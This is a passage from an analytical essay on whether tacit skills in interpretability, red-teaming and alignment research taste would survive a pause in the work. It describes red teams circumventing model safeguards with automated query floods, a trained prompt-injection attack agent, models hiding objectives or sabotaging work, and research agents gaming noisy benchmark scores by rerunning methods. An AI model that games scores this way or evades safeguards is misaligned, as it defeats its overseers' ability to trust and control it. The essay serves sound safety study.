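Sheshadri and colleagues' other main finding is better evidence that judgement matters. They checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour, and found that agents often failed even when it did. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap". An agent might use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. It might also follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and dismiss it as incidental.

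Developers could probably fix the first problem by telling an agent to use a tool more often. Recognising which of many odd results matters is closer to what weapons designers meant by judgement. But the study measured only the judgement of AI agents, with no human auditors for comparison. Agents also fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. These results date from 2025 and early 2026, and agents built on newer models may well do better.

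Anthropic has not fully automated the work. In a later exercise, it asked a human auditor and an automated agent to work together to identify which of five models would sabotage its work. Three would, and two were harmless. The exercise used a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model, so the normal audit presumably still involves a person.

### Learning the method without its inventors

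Two months after *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to see how the output changes. Anyone with a ready-made transcoder can use it without working through the mathematics, so it serves as a black box for much of the method. The user can annotate the graph but still has to decide which features belong together.

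Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers a two-part video course called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies". It also reports that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the original work. Anthropic was one of the five, so people who had already made the method work were available to help, as with Collins's lasers. The replications are therefore not good evidence that documents alone are enough.

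Outsiders may need less help with the J-lens, which requires one matrix per layer and no second network. Within months of its publication, Hugging Face's *J-Space* set out to reproduce a small example on an open model. That is closer to learning from documents alone, though reproducing a known example is much easier than discovering something new about a model.

Practitioners say mentors matter. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has written guides for people learning on their own but also advises them to find a mentor if they can. MATS, a training programme in alignment research, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

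This evidence is testimony, and mentors may only speed up what people could learn alone. There seems to be no published trial in which equally able beginners had the same software and tutorials but only some had a mentor. The admissions in *Circuit Tracing* about hand labelling and arbitrary thresholds are more credible than general praise for mentoring, because the researchers were describing weaknesses in their own method.

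The table applies the earlier tests for tacitness to each step.

| Step | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour to study | So far learned only by practice | Some blind spots are in print, but researchers can't reliably predict which prompts will work |
| Training a network to find features | Written down | Equations, settings and costs are public |
| Drawing and pruning the graph | Written down | Free software does it |
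| Naming features | Writable at a cost | Exact plots work for arithmetic and the J-lens supplies some words, but vaguer ideas are harder |
| Grouping features | So far learned only by practice | Automatic methods fell short in 2025 |
| Changing features to test an explanation | Mostly written down | Software does it, though users must choose how strongly to intervene and in which layers |
| Deciding what the results mean | So far learned only by practice | AI agents often miss evidence that their tools have found |

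"Learned only by practice" does not mean that a mentor is essential, since people can also practise alone. The evidence for these entries is uneven. What is known about choosing behaviours and grouping features comes from researchers' own accounts. Of the three, only deciding what results mean has been measured, and those measurements come from AI agents.

### When the method goes out of use

Even real craft may not be worth keeping. Researchers who worked with SAEs learned how heavily to penalise the use of many features and how to recognise common faults. In "feature splitting", one idea breaks up into many narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during", but found none that was active on all twelve of the prompts they tried, each of which led to that word. In "feature absorption", a specific feature takes over part of a general one,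 which can leave the general one covering American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with SAEs. The team had used SAEs to detect harmful requests, but a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs.

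Researchers kept using SAEs after this, partly because an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Anthropic found that interpretability tools were among the keys to winning the hidden-objective game. In *AuditBench*, SAEs gave limited help overall but sometimes made a large difference. One model quietly opposed AI regulation, and the agent never found this behaviour by conversation alone. With an SAE, the agent saw that features for AI governance were active on unrelated prompts and worked out the behaviour from that.

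If methods like the J-lens replace SAEs, it will hardly matter whether anyone remembers how to tune an SAE. Other skills will carry over, such as distrusting a neat label until an intervention has tested it. Researchers will also need new skills, such as telling a meaningful list of words from noise.

This rapid turnover also affects how much researchers write down, as Cowan, David and Foray would expect. Ameisen and colleagues published a great deal about their transcoders but thought better methods would probably follow. Researchers who expect to replace a tool soon have little reason to write a complete manual for it, so the newest skills are likely to be the least well recorded.

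## Red-teaming: how much rests on intuition

A red-teamer can start with a chatbot and a keyboard, while interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals. Some red-teamers are much better than others, and the good ones often say they work by intuition.

Red-teamers begin with a guess about where a system will fail. They try variations on a request, look for odd responses and decide which ones matter. They turn those into tests that other people can repeat.

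*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team checked an image generator for gender bias. The team asked for pictures of everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It sent each request 50 times and labelled the people by hand. One picture of a male boss doesn't prove bias, but from 50 pictures the team can calculate a rate and measure it again after the developers change the system.

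Counting the pictures of each gender is routine, but it takes skill to think of requests that leave gender open and to decide how lopsided the pictures must be to warrant concern.

### How early red-teamers learned

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. At the time, companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. The researchers started with people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

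The researchers recorded nearly 27 hours of video. After the first interview, they also asked people to share their screens and demonstrate an attack while explaining it. They tagged more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the tags into themes.

The demonstrations make this better evidence than ordinary interviews, because people often describe their own skills badly. But the sample leaves out anyone who worked privately, and only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part. One interviewee also joined the researchers and helped analyse the transcripts.

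Interviewees had learned mostly from one another and by trial and error. One described the community as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who ended up in the same group chats and played with each other's ideas, as in improvised comedy. Another interviewee would start with an idle question about what a model might do, then spend an hour or two trying variations. A professional red team started with an academic framework, but went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users were doing.

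The builders of the TEA laser needed visits and telephone calls, but these red-teamers learned a good deal from strangers' posts and screenshots. By the earlier tests for tacitness, that counts against the idea that the skill requires an apprenticeship. Unlike the laser builders, they could also practise on the same model as everyone else at almost no cost and find out within seconds whether an idea had worked.

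Still, experienced people said they knew things they couldn't easily explain. One relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another objected to calling his methods a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and compared them instead to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Inie and colleagues concluded that the craft depends on "tacit and experiential knowledge", and that reducing it to an automated process would lose part of it.

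Some of this knowledge may have been tacit only because the interviewees kept poor records. Most had no organised way of storing their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one. The researchers sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 specific techniques using the interviews alone. This shows that practitioners could have written down much more than they did, although such a list wouldn't help a beginner decide which method to try first.

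### What Microsoft's red team leaves to people

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products. It could no longer do everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, free software that generates variations of a prompt, runs known kinds of attack and scores the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it lets them cover far more risks but should not replace people.

People decide which risks to look for. The team starts with the harm a product could do in the setting where customers will use it, then works backwards to how that harm could happen. The same language model is more dangerous when summarising patients' records than when helping somebody write a story. People also have to define new kinds of harm, because standard benchmarks measure only harms that people have already named. As models became more persuasive, for example, the team had to work out how criminals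 might use them in scams.

Judging the results can also require people. The team found that language models could recognise hate speech or sexual content well enough, but graded responses about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction less reliably. It brought in specialists to assess responses that neither its staff nor a model could.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add cultural competence and emotional intelligence. The team has tested how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and argues that only people can judge the full range of such conversations. They don't report a comparison between human and automated judges, so this is an experienced team's opinion. The team was writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, including examples of acceptable and risky responses. If the guidelines work, they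 will turn some of this judgement into explicit knowledge.

### People and machines on the same targets

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people try to solve puzzles by getting past the protections of AI systems. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of the company's records, covering 1,674 users and 30 puzzles. People who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who did it all by hand. Successful manual attempts were quicker, with a median time of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those that used automation.

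Neither difference is strong evidence about intuition, because people chose for themselves whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, which makes manual work look fast. People who write programs may also be more skilled or more persistent, which would make automation look more successful. In more than half of the "automated" cases, the person had also worked by hand, so the study mostly compares people who had a program with people who didn't.

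*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares a public competition with an automated search more closely, using 29 scenarios that both attempted. In each scenario, at least one competitor succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But more than 500 people entered the competition, and the search had only one run at each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

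In 2025, a strong individual and a decent program did about equally well, and a crowd beat both. The crowd may have won because its members tried different things, not because any of them had unusual intuition. Nasr and colleagues looked quickly through the search's successful attacks and didn't notice any strategy that people hadn't already published.

By July 2026, machines were ahead of human red-teamers on at least one kind of task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The agent attacked a varied group of models that were being trained at the same time to resist it. It earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, the agent had to find new approaches.

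OpenAI tested the agent, which had learned by practising against other models, on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It found more working attacks than the human competitors had. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the competitors even when it couldn't try out an attack first. These are OpenAI's own results, and the people and the agent worked under different conditions. Even so, practice produced an agent that did better than people who supposedly had intuition.

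### What automation has taken over

Machines now do most of the work of varying probes and repeating tests, along with the simpler scoring. GPT-Red also does some of the guessing, since it selects its own approach to a goal. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its weaker predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

People still set the goal and decide what counts as a failure. An agent in this position could cheat by changing things a real attacker couldn't reach, so Wallace and colleagues limited what counted as a valid attack and used automatic checks to reject the rest. An agent rewarded only for a specified failure also has no incentive to report something odd that nobody asked about. None of these comparisons measured how well agents notice such things, and the auditing agents in the previous section were often bad at it.

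At Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, people decide what to look for and a machine does much of the searching. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team questioning a system, getting a refusal and then using a custom program to send thousands of automated questions until the system answered. The team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated method that works against the best-defended systems.

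The team's leader, Xander Davies, was 25. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) included university red-teamers aged 21 to 28. People can evidently learn red-teaming in less than the ten years that weapons designers said they needed, though the field is so young that nobody knows how much better a person would be after ten years.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns, however, that automation may limit people's opportunities to develop expertise. If beginners learn by trying hundreds of variations themselves, a program that does this for them may leave them unable to judge the results.

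### Three things people call intuition

Red-teamers use "intuition" to mean subject expertise, familiarity with a family of models, or skill in designing tests. A hiatus in alignment research would affect these three very differently.

Subject expertise lets a doctor recognise dangerous chatbot advice that looks sensible to everybody else. Some of this expertise is tacit, like the bedside skill of Polanyi's medical student. But hospitals, universities and security companies teach it for their own reasons, so it would survive even if every red team closed. *Beyond manual red teaming*, from the company Faculty, describes software that uses experts efficiently by starting many conversations with a model and letting an expert take over any that look promising. Faculty tried this with seven biology experts, too few to establish how much it helps.

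Models also hold a growing share of explicit subject expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now far surpass people with doctorates on some specialised knowledge in chemistry and biology. Answering questions well isn't the same as judging whether an answer would help a criminal, but Microsoft's finding that models were unreliable graders may not hold for future models.

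Familiarity with a model family is a sense of what a particular model can do and where it tends to go wrong. This is probably the most tacit of the three, since people build it up over many hours of use and often can't explain their hunches. But it isn't rare, because the model's developers have it and so do many heavy users who have never thought of themselves as red-teamers. As long as somebody keeps a working copy of the model, a newcomer can acquire it by practising, an opportunity weapons designers didn't have after the test ban.

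Designing tests well means choosing a question whose answer would matter and finding a fair way to measure it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* how much depends on one part of test design, the instructions. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method, varying only the instructions and the target. The success rate depended on how precisely the instructions named the risk, how long they were and whether they included examples. Attacks whose instructions defined the harm succeeded less often.

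An experienced person might not have guessed that last result, and now anyone can read it. Experiments like this turn some of the skill of test design into explicit knowledge. People also pass on finished tests as datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who create or reuse them. A dataset preserves the questions, but not the ability to notice when they no longer cover the important risks. Experimental scientists and security testers have a similar ability, though they would have to learn what is specific to AI.

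### Does the intuition go out of date?

If each new model fails in its own way, a red-teamer's intuition will soon be worthless, and losing it will hardly matter. Inie and colleagues found some support for this. Their interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next, and many of the techniques the interviewees had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models by the time the study was published.

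Techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. One interviewee repeated another red-teamer's remark that the classic form of prompt injection no longer seemed to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether prompt injection itself had lasted only from early to late 2022. But in 2026 OpenAI was still using as much computing power to train GPT-Red to find prompt injections as it used for some of its largest training runs of that kind. Understanding the general weakness was therefore still useful to a red-teamer after one version of it had gone.

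*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that some strategies people discover don't arise naturally in automated systems, and that these strategies transfer well to other models. GPT-Red also succeeded against models it hadn't trained with. Both results imply that models fail in some of the same ways.

The AI Security Institute's experience is harder to interpret. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, though they still found one. Much of what they knew may have stopped being useful, or it may have been as useful as ever and the safeguards were better. To find out which, someone would have to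 give a new model to veterans and to equally able newcomers and see who finds its failures first. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

Much of what red-teamers know goes out of date because developers fix the failures that red-teamers report. If all AI development stopped, the models would stay the same and old hunches about them would still be useful. The hunches would lose their value fastest if red-teaming stopped while developers kept releasing new models.

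## Experimental judgement and research taste

Software now does much of the routine work in interpretability and red-teaming, but people still mostly choose what to investigate and interpret the results. Researchers call the skill behind these decisions "research taste". MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, describes it as the ability to spot promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Research taste overlaps with what weapons designers called judgement.

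Research taste covers several decisions, and a researcher can be good at some and bad at others. Choosing a question probably matters most, because even perfect experiments can't make a project useful if nobody needs the answer. It is also hard to practise, since a researcher may not discover for months that a project was a poor choice.

Small, informative experiments give quicker feedback. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave problems in AI development to experts and to language models. The experts typically changed one thing at a time. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance between runs. The best experts later discarded any one-off improvement smaller than this variation.

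Researchers also have to distrust results that look too good. Neel Nanda warns in *My research process* (2025) that too little scepticism doesn't feel like a fault from the inside and "just feels like doing research". Checking a result can be easy once someone thinks to do it. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a figure in it showed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper that came out that December.

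Knowing when to give up on an idea is a separate skill. A researcher who lacks it may spend a year on an idea that will never work, or abandon a good one after one weak test.

### A low score that was partly an artefact

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, each in response to a question, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against real attacks. Ten safety researchers scored them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher confidently scored one proposal much higher than the other.

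Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Fable 5 averaged 60% over all 92 pairs, but it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It must therefore have got only about four of the other 18 right, while random guessing would get about nine. Something was probably pushing it towards the wrong answers on those 18, so the low average doesn't show that models have hardly any taste in safety research.

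Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations for their choices. Both people and models had been told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet when two proposals shared a question, the question seemed to drive the models' choices 42% of the time, compared with 5% for other pairs. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

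This was a good small experiment because the two explanations predicted different results. If the models had simply lacked taste, hiding the question should have made no difference.

Part of the low score therefore came from how the test presented the proposals. But eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, and 69% is still below 77%. One could also argue that a researcher with good taste would not have let the question distract them.

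The human score deserves the same suspicion. When the researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the text. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. The 77% comes from a still narrower set, so it measures how often experts agree on the cases they find clearest.

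### How researchers say they learn it

In *How I think about my research process* (2025), Nanda writes that beginners are rarely good at the strategic side of research. He thinks the best way to learn is to try things, predict what will happen and see which predictions were right. A mentor can speed this up by providing "supervised data", an expert's answer for the learner to compare with their own. On this account a mentor saves time but isn't essential, because the learner will eventually learn the same things from experiments.

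MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste is perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to cultivate. Organisations were short of senior people to teach it. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers preferred people who needed little guidance.

They also found taste hard to recognise from a distance. They learned far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from interviews or even publications. Three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who did well only under close supervision.

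MATS describes these findings as impressions rather than measurements. It also has a stake in them, because its main activity is matching newcomers with mentors. And a shortage of mentors doesn't prove that nobody could write the skill down, just as a shortage of maths teachers doesn't prove that algebra can't be put in a textbook. Any field that grows quickly will have too few experienced people, and they may find talking less work than writing, as the economists in the codification debate would expect.

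Candidates are hard to judge on paper, which is somewhat better evidence that taste is tacit. MATS has still tried to score research taste. At one stage of selection for its summer 2026 programme, about 394 of some 600 applicants took a written test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Such a test may identify people who have the skill without showing anyone how to acquire it.

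Most technical organisations interviewed expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. They assumed AI will learn to run experiments much sooner than it learns to choose them.

### Predicting which idea will work

Predicting whether an idea will work is one part of research taste that can be checked against results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards. They removed the results and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks.

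In one study, researchers trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas, telling it only which idea had won, and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea. Without this training, the leading models tested did about as well as chance.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts and gave them 45 pairs about language models, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system for 29 (64.4%). Selecting the best expert on each topic after the results were known, which favours the humans, still gave only 60%.

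The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each sided with the majority about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

The comparison was a little unfair to the experts. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and worked from summaries, whereas a researcher may think about an idea for weeks before trying it. The gap between them and the system was also only seven pairs. In another test, on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas whose results the system could not have seen, it was right 21 times, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time.

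Still, the experts' poor results are a reason not to take their confidence at face value. There was no sign in this test that their taste includes a reliable sense of which method will score higher. They may be better at judging whether an idea is worth trying at all, which the test didn't measure.

Choosing between two ideas is also easier than having a good one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed tasks and methods similar to the researchers' but rarely the same concrete approaches.

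An original proposal would score badly on such a comparison, since nobody else would have had the idea. But experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals fell furthest short of the human papers on expected success, and the ones that resembled no human paper did worst of all. Few of the models' unusual ideas seem to have been good ones that researchers had missed.

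### Research with a score to aim at

Models do much better when they can run experiments and see a score. Jaffe and Sherburn separated this part of taste from programming skill. On eight tasks, the expert or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out for everybody. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. They measured taste by how much computing time it saves:

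compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much time as the expert. The "expert" on each task was the best of at least two people, and 24 people took part in all. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts at these tasks, though it is unclear by how much.

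The models remained worse at deciding whether a result meant anything. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck. Its training data must have included the advice to do this many times, so this looks like an example of Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Jaffe and Sherburn classified hundreds of model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

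The tasks also gave quick, clear scores, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. No one in the study had to choose a problem either.

In work for Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something similar on alignment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared what they found. Each test took about half an hour of training, and a run could last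 up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

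Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The researchers were allowed one guess, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The best of many noisy scores is also usually too high. If 150 equally good methods each received one score with a typical random error of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was.

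Some agents exploited this. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so it could evidently recognise an artefact but had a reason to keep it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from cheating.

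Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods. People would then still decide what counts as a failure and how to measure it, which takes at least as much taste as finding a fix.

### The same model without a score

Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on.

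An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

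Both agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within fourteen hours and concluded that no good method existed, though it had 110 hours left. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents were also bad at using criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. They did sometimes catch an artefact. After an AI reviewer rejected the persona paper, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own and found that the paper's main claim no longer held, but it had no better idea to replace it with.

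These results call for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Two papers is a very small sample, though a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failings. Newer models may do better, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, well below Opus 5.5's.

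The difference between the two studies can't all be due to the score. Chen's agents could also test an idea in half an hour, and they had to beat untrained models and one-shot human ideas rather than satisfy reviewers at a leading conference. But a score does make several parts of taste less necessary. An agent that can see its score doesn't have to decide whether a result is interesting, and when an idea fails, it can try another.

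### What outcomes can and can't teach

If people can learn research taste from outcomes, then a beginner without a mentor needs many attempts and accurate results. Researchers in the field could help by maintaining its benchmarks and recording failed experiments as well as successful ones.

Machines may also be able to store some of the skill. GPT-4.1 became better at predicting results when Wen and colleagues trained it on outcomes alone, but not when they trained it on its own written explanations. So the model learned something useful that nobody had put into words, and its developers can copy the model. People could use it without being able to learn from it how to make the same judgements themselves.

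However, a stored predictor would probably go out of date. The same training improved GPT-3.5, an older model, much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because it knew less about recent research. Somebody would have to keep supplying new results, which would be impossible during a hiatus.

Other researchers use different outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses results from public leaderboards, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations. Citations cover many more kinds of research than benchmarks do, but they take years to accumulate and reflect how useful or fashionable other researchers found a paper rather than whether it was right.

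Some alignment questions have no such record. Nobody can yet check a forecast of how a much more capable system will behave, and without knowing what a model believes, it is hard to tell whether it is deceiving someone. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, note that many of the tasks people hope AI will do to manage its own risks lack practical feedback from experiments and depend on the sort of argument used in philosophy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

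On these questions, researchers have to rely on one another's opinions, as Baig and colleagues did when they used expert agreement to decide which proposal was better. A model trained to match those opinions would learn the experts' mistakes along with their insights, and so would an apprentice. Someone who spends years with a respected mentor may learn to make the mentor's choices, and the two of them may never find out whether those choices were good.

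## Would alignment skills be lost if the work stopped?

At least some of the skill in interpretability, red-teaming and experimental judgement is tacit for now. Whether a hiatus would destroy it depends on MacKenzie and Spinardi's other premises, about how people acquire such skill, how it fades and what the surviving records leave out. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these premises hold for alignment research, so the answers here are inferences from evidence collected for other reasons.

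The answer also depends on which work stops. If all work on advanced AI ended, existing models would stay as they were, and hardly anyone would practise skills similar to those used in alignment research. If only alignment research ended, perhaps because its funders withdrew, AI companies would still employ people with related skills, but they would also keep releasing models that no alignment researcher had studied.

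### A small and very young field

About 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, counted as full-time jobs, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post. The technical total had been growing by about 21% a year, and most of the growth had come since 2020. At that rate, it would reach a little over 700 by late 2026.

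The count is rough because its author looked at organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each one. A commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The count also leaves out people at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. In the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author suspected that safety research at universities had grown faster than the new organisations, which would also make the total too low.

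Whatever the total is, few of these people have been in the field for long. The post's model gives about 50 researchers in 2015, but its author accepts that this is too many, and someone who was around then remembers at most 30. On these figures, at most about one in twelve researchers working in 2025 could have had ten years' experience, the time weapons designers said full training took. If the work paused now, most researchers would be only partway through their training. There would be less skill to lose than in a mature field, but also very few people who could teach it afterwards.

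### How long newcomers take to become useful

A new weapons designer took about five years to become useful, but some alignment work takes much less time to learn. Published advice for beginners in interpretability suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days, then research sprints of a week or two. This advice is about how to start and doesn't measure how long people take. Employers told MATS that even three months was often too short to tell who could work independently.

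Other work takes years to learn. Engineers who put safety measures into a commercial model must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS reports that nobody can study this work outside the leading AI companies, and that it requires engineering skills people usually develop over years in industry. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff.

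People in the field disagree about how quickly experienced professionals from elsewhere can adapt. Staff at several AI safety organisations have suggested that a competent senior person could learn enough within weeks to do most jobs in operations and management. At least one organiser doubts this is possible without far more individual mentoring than anybody is likely to provide.

Neither side has data, and both are arguing about people who run organisations, not about researchers. But if the sceptic is right that newcomers need a lot of mentoring to learn quickly, they would learn more slowly after a hiatus, when mentors would be even scarcer.

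### The premises applied to three skills

The table assumes that alignment research stops for ten years while companies go on developing AI.

| Skill | Do newcomers need contact with practitioners? | Who else would keep practising it? | What would remain? | How soon would its holders be out of practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability craft | Not to run the tools. Unclear for grouping features and judging results | Some university researchers, and engineers who debug models | Papers, free software and open models, but not access to closed ones | Within a year or two for particular tools, more slowly for general habits such as distrusting neat labels |
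| Red-teaming intuition | Mostly not, since early red-teamers learned from strangers' posts | Security testers, heavy users and companies that sell AI products | Datasets, attack software and any old models that somebody keeps running | Within months for hunches about particular models, more slowly for test design |
| Experimental judgement | Unknown. Researchers say mentors save time | Machine-learning researchers and other experimental scientists, though not on safety questions | Papers and benchmarks, with few records of failed projects | Unknown, and hard for anyone to notice |

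The entries for red-teaming are the least doubtful. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to find out how it fails, so red-teaming would probably continue under another name.

It is harder to say whether interpretability researchers need a teacher. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports frustration among academic language researchers, who complain that newcomers to the field don't engage with mainstream academic work and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

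This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve a craft on paper, because the newcomers missed methods that were already in print. But it also suggests that some methods are easy to reinvent, since trainees did so without knowing the methods existed. After a hiatus, that ease would matter more than the neglected papers. The complaint doesn't cover the harder steps, such as deciding which features belong together.

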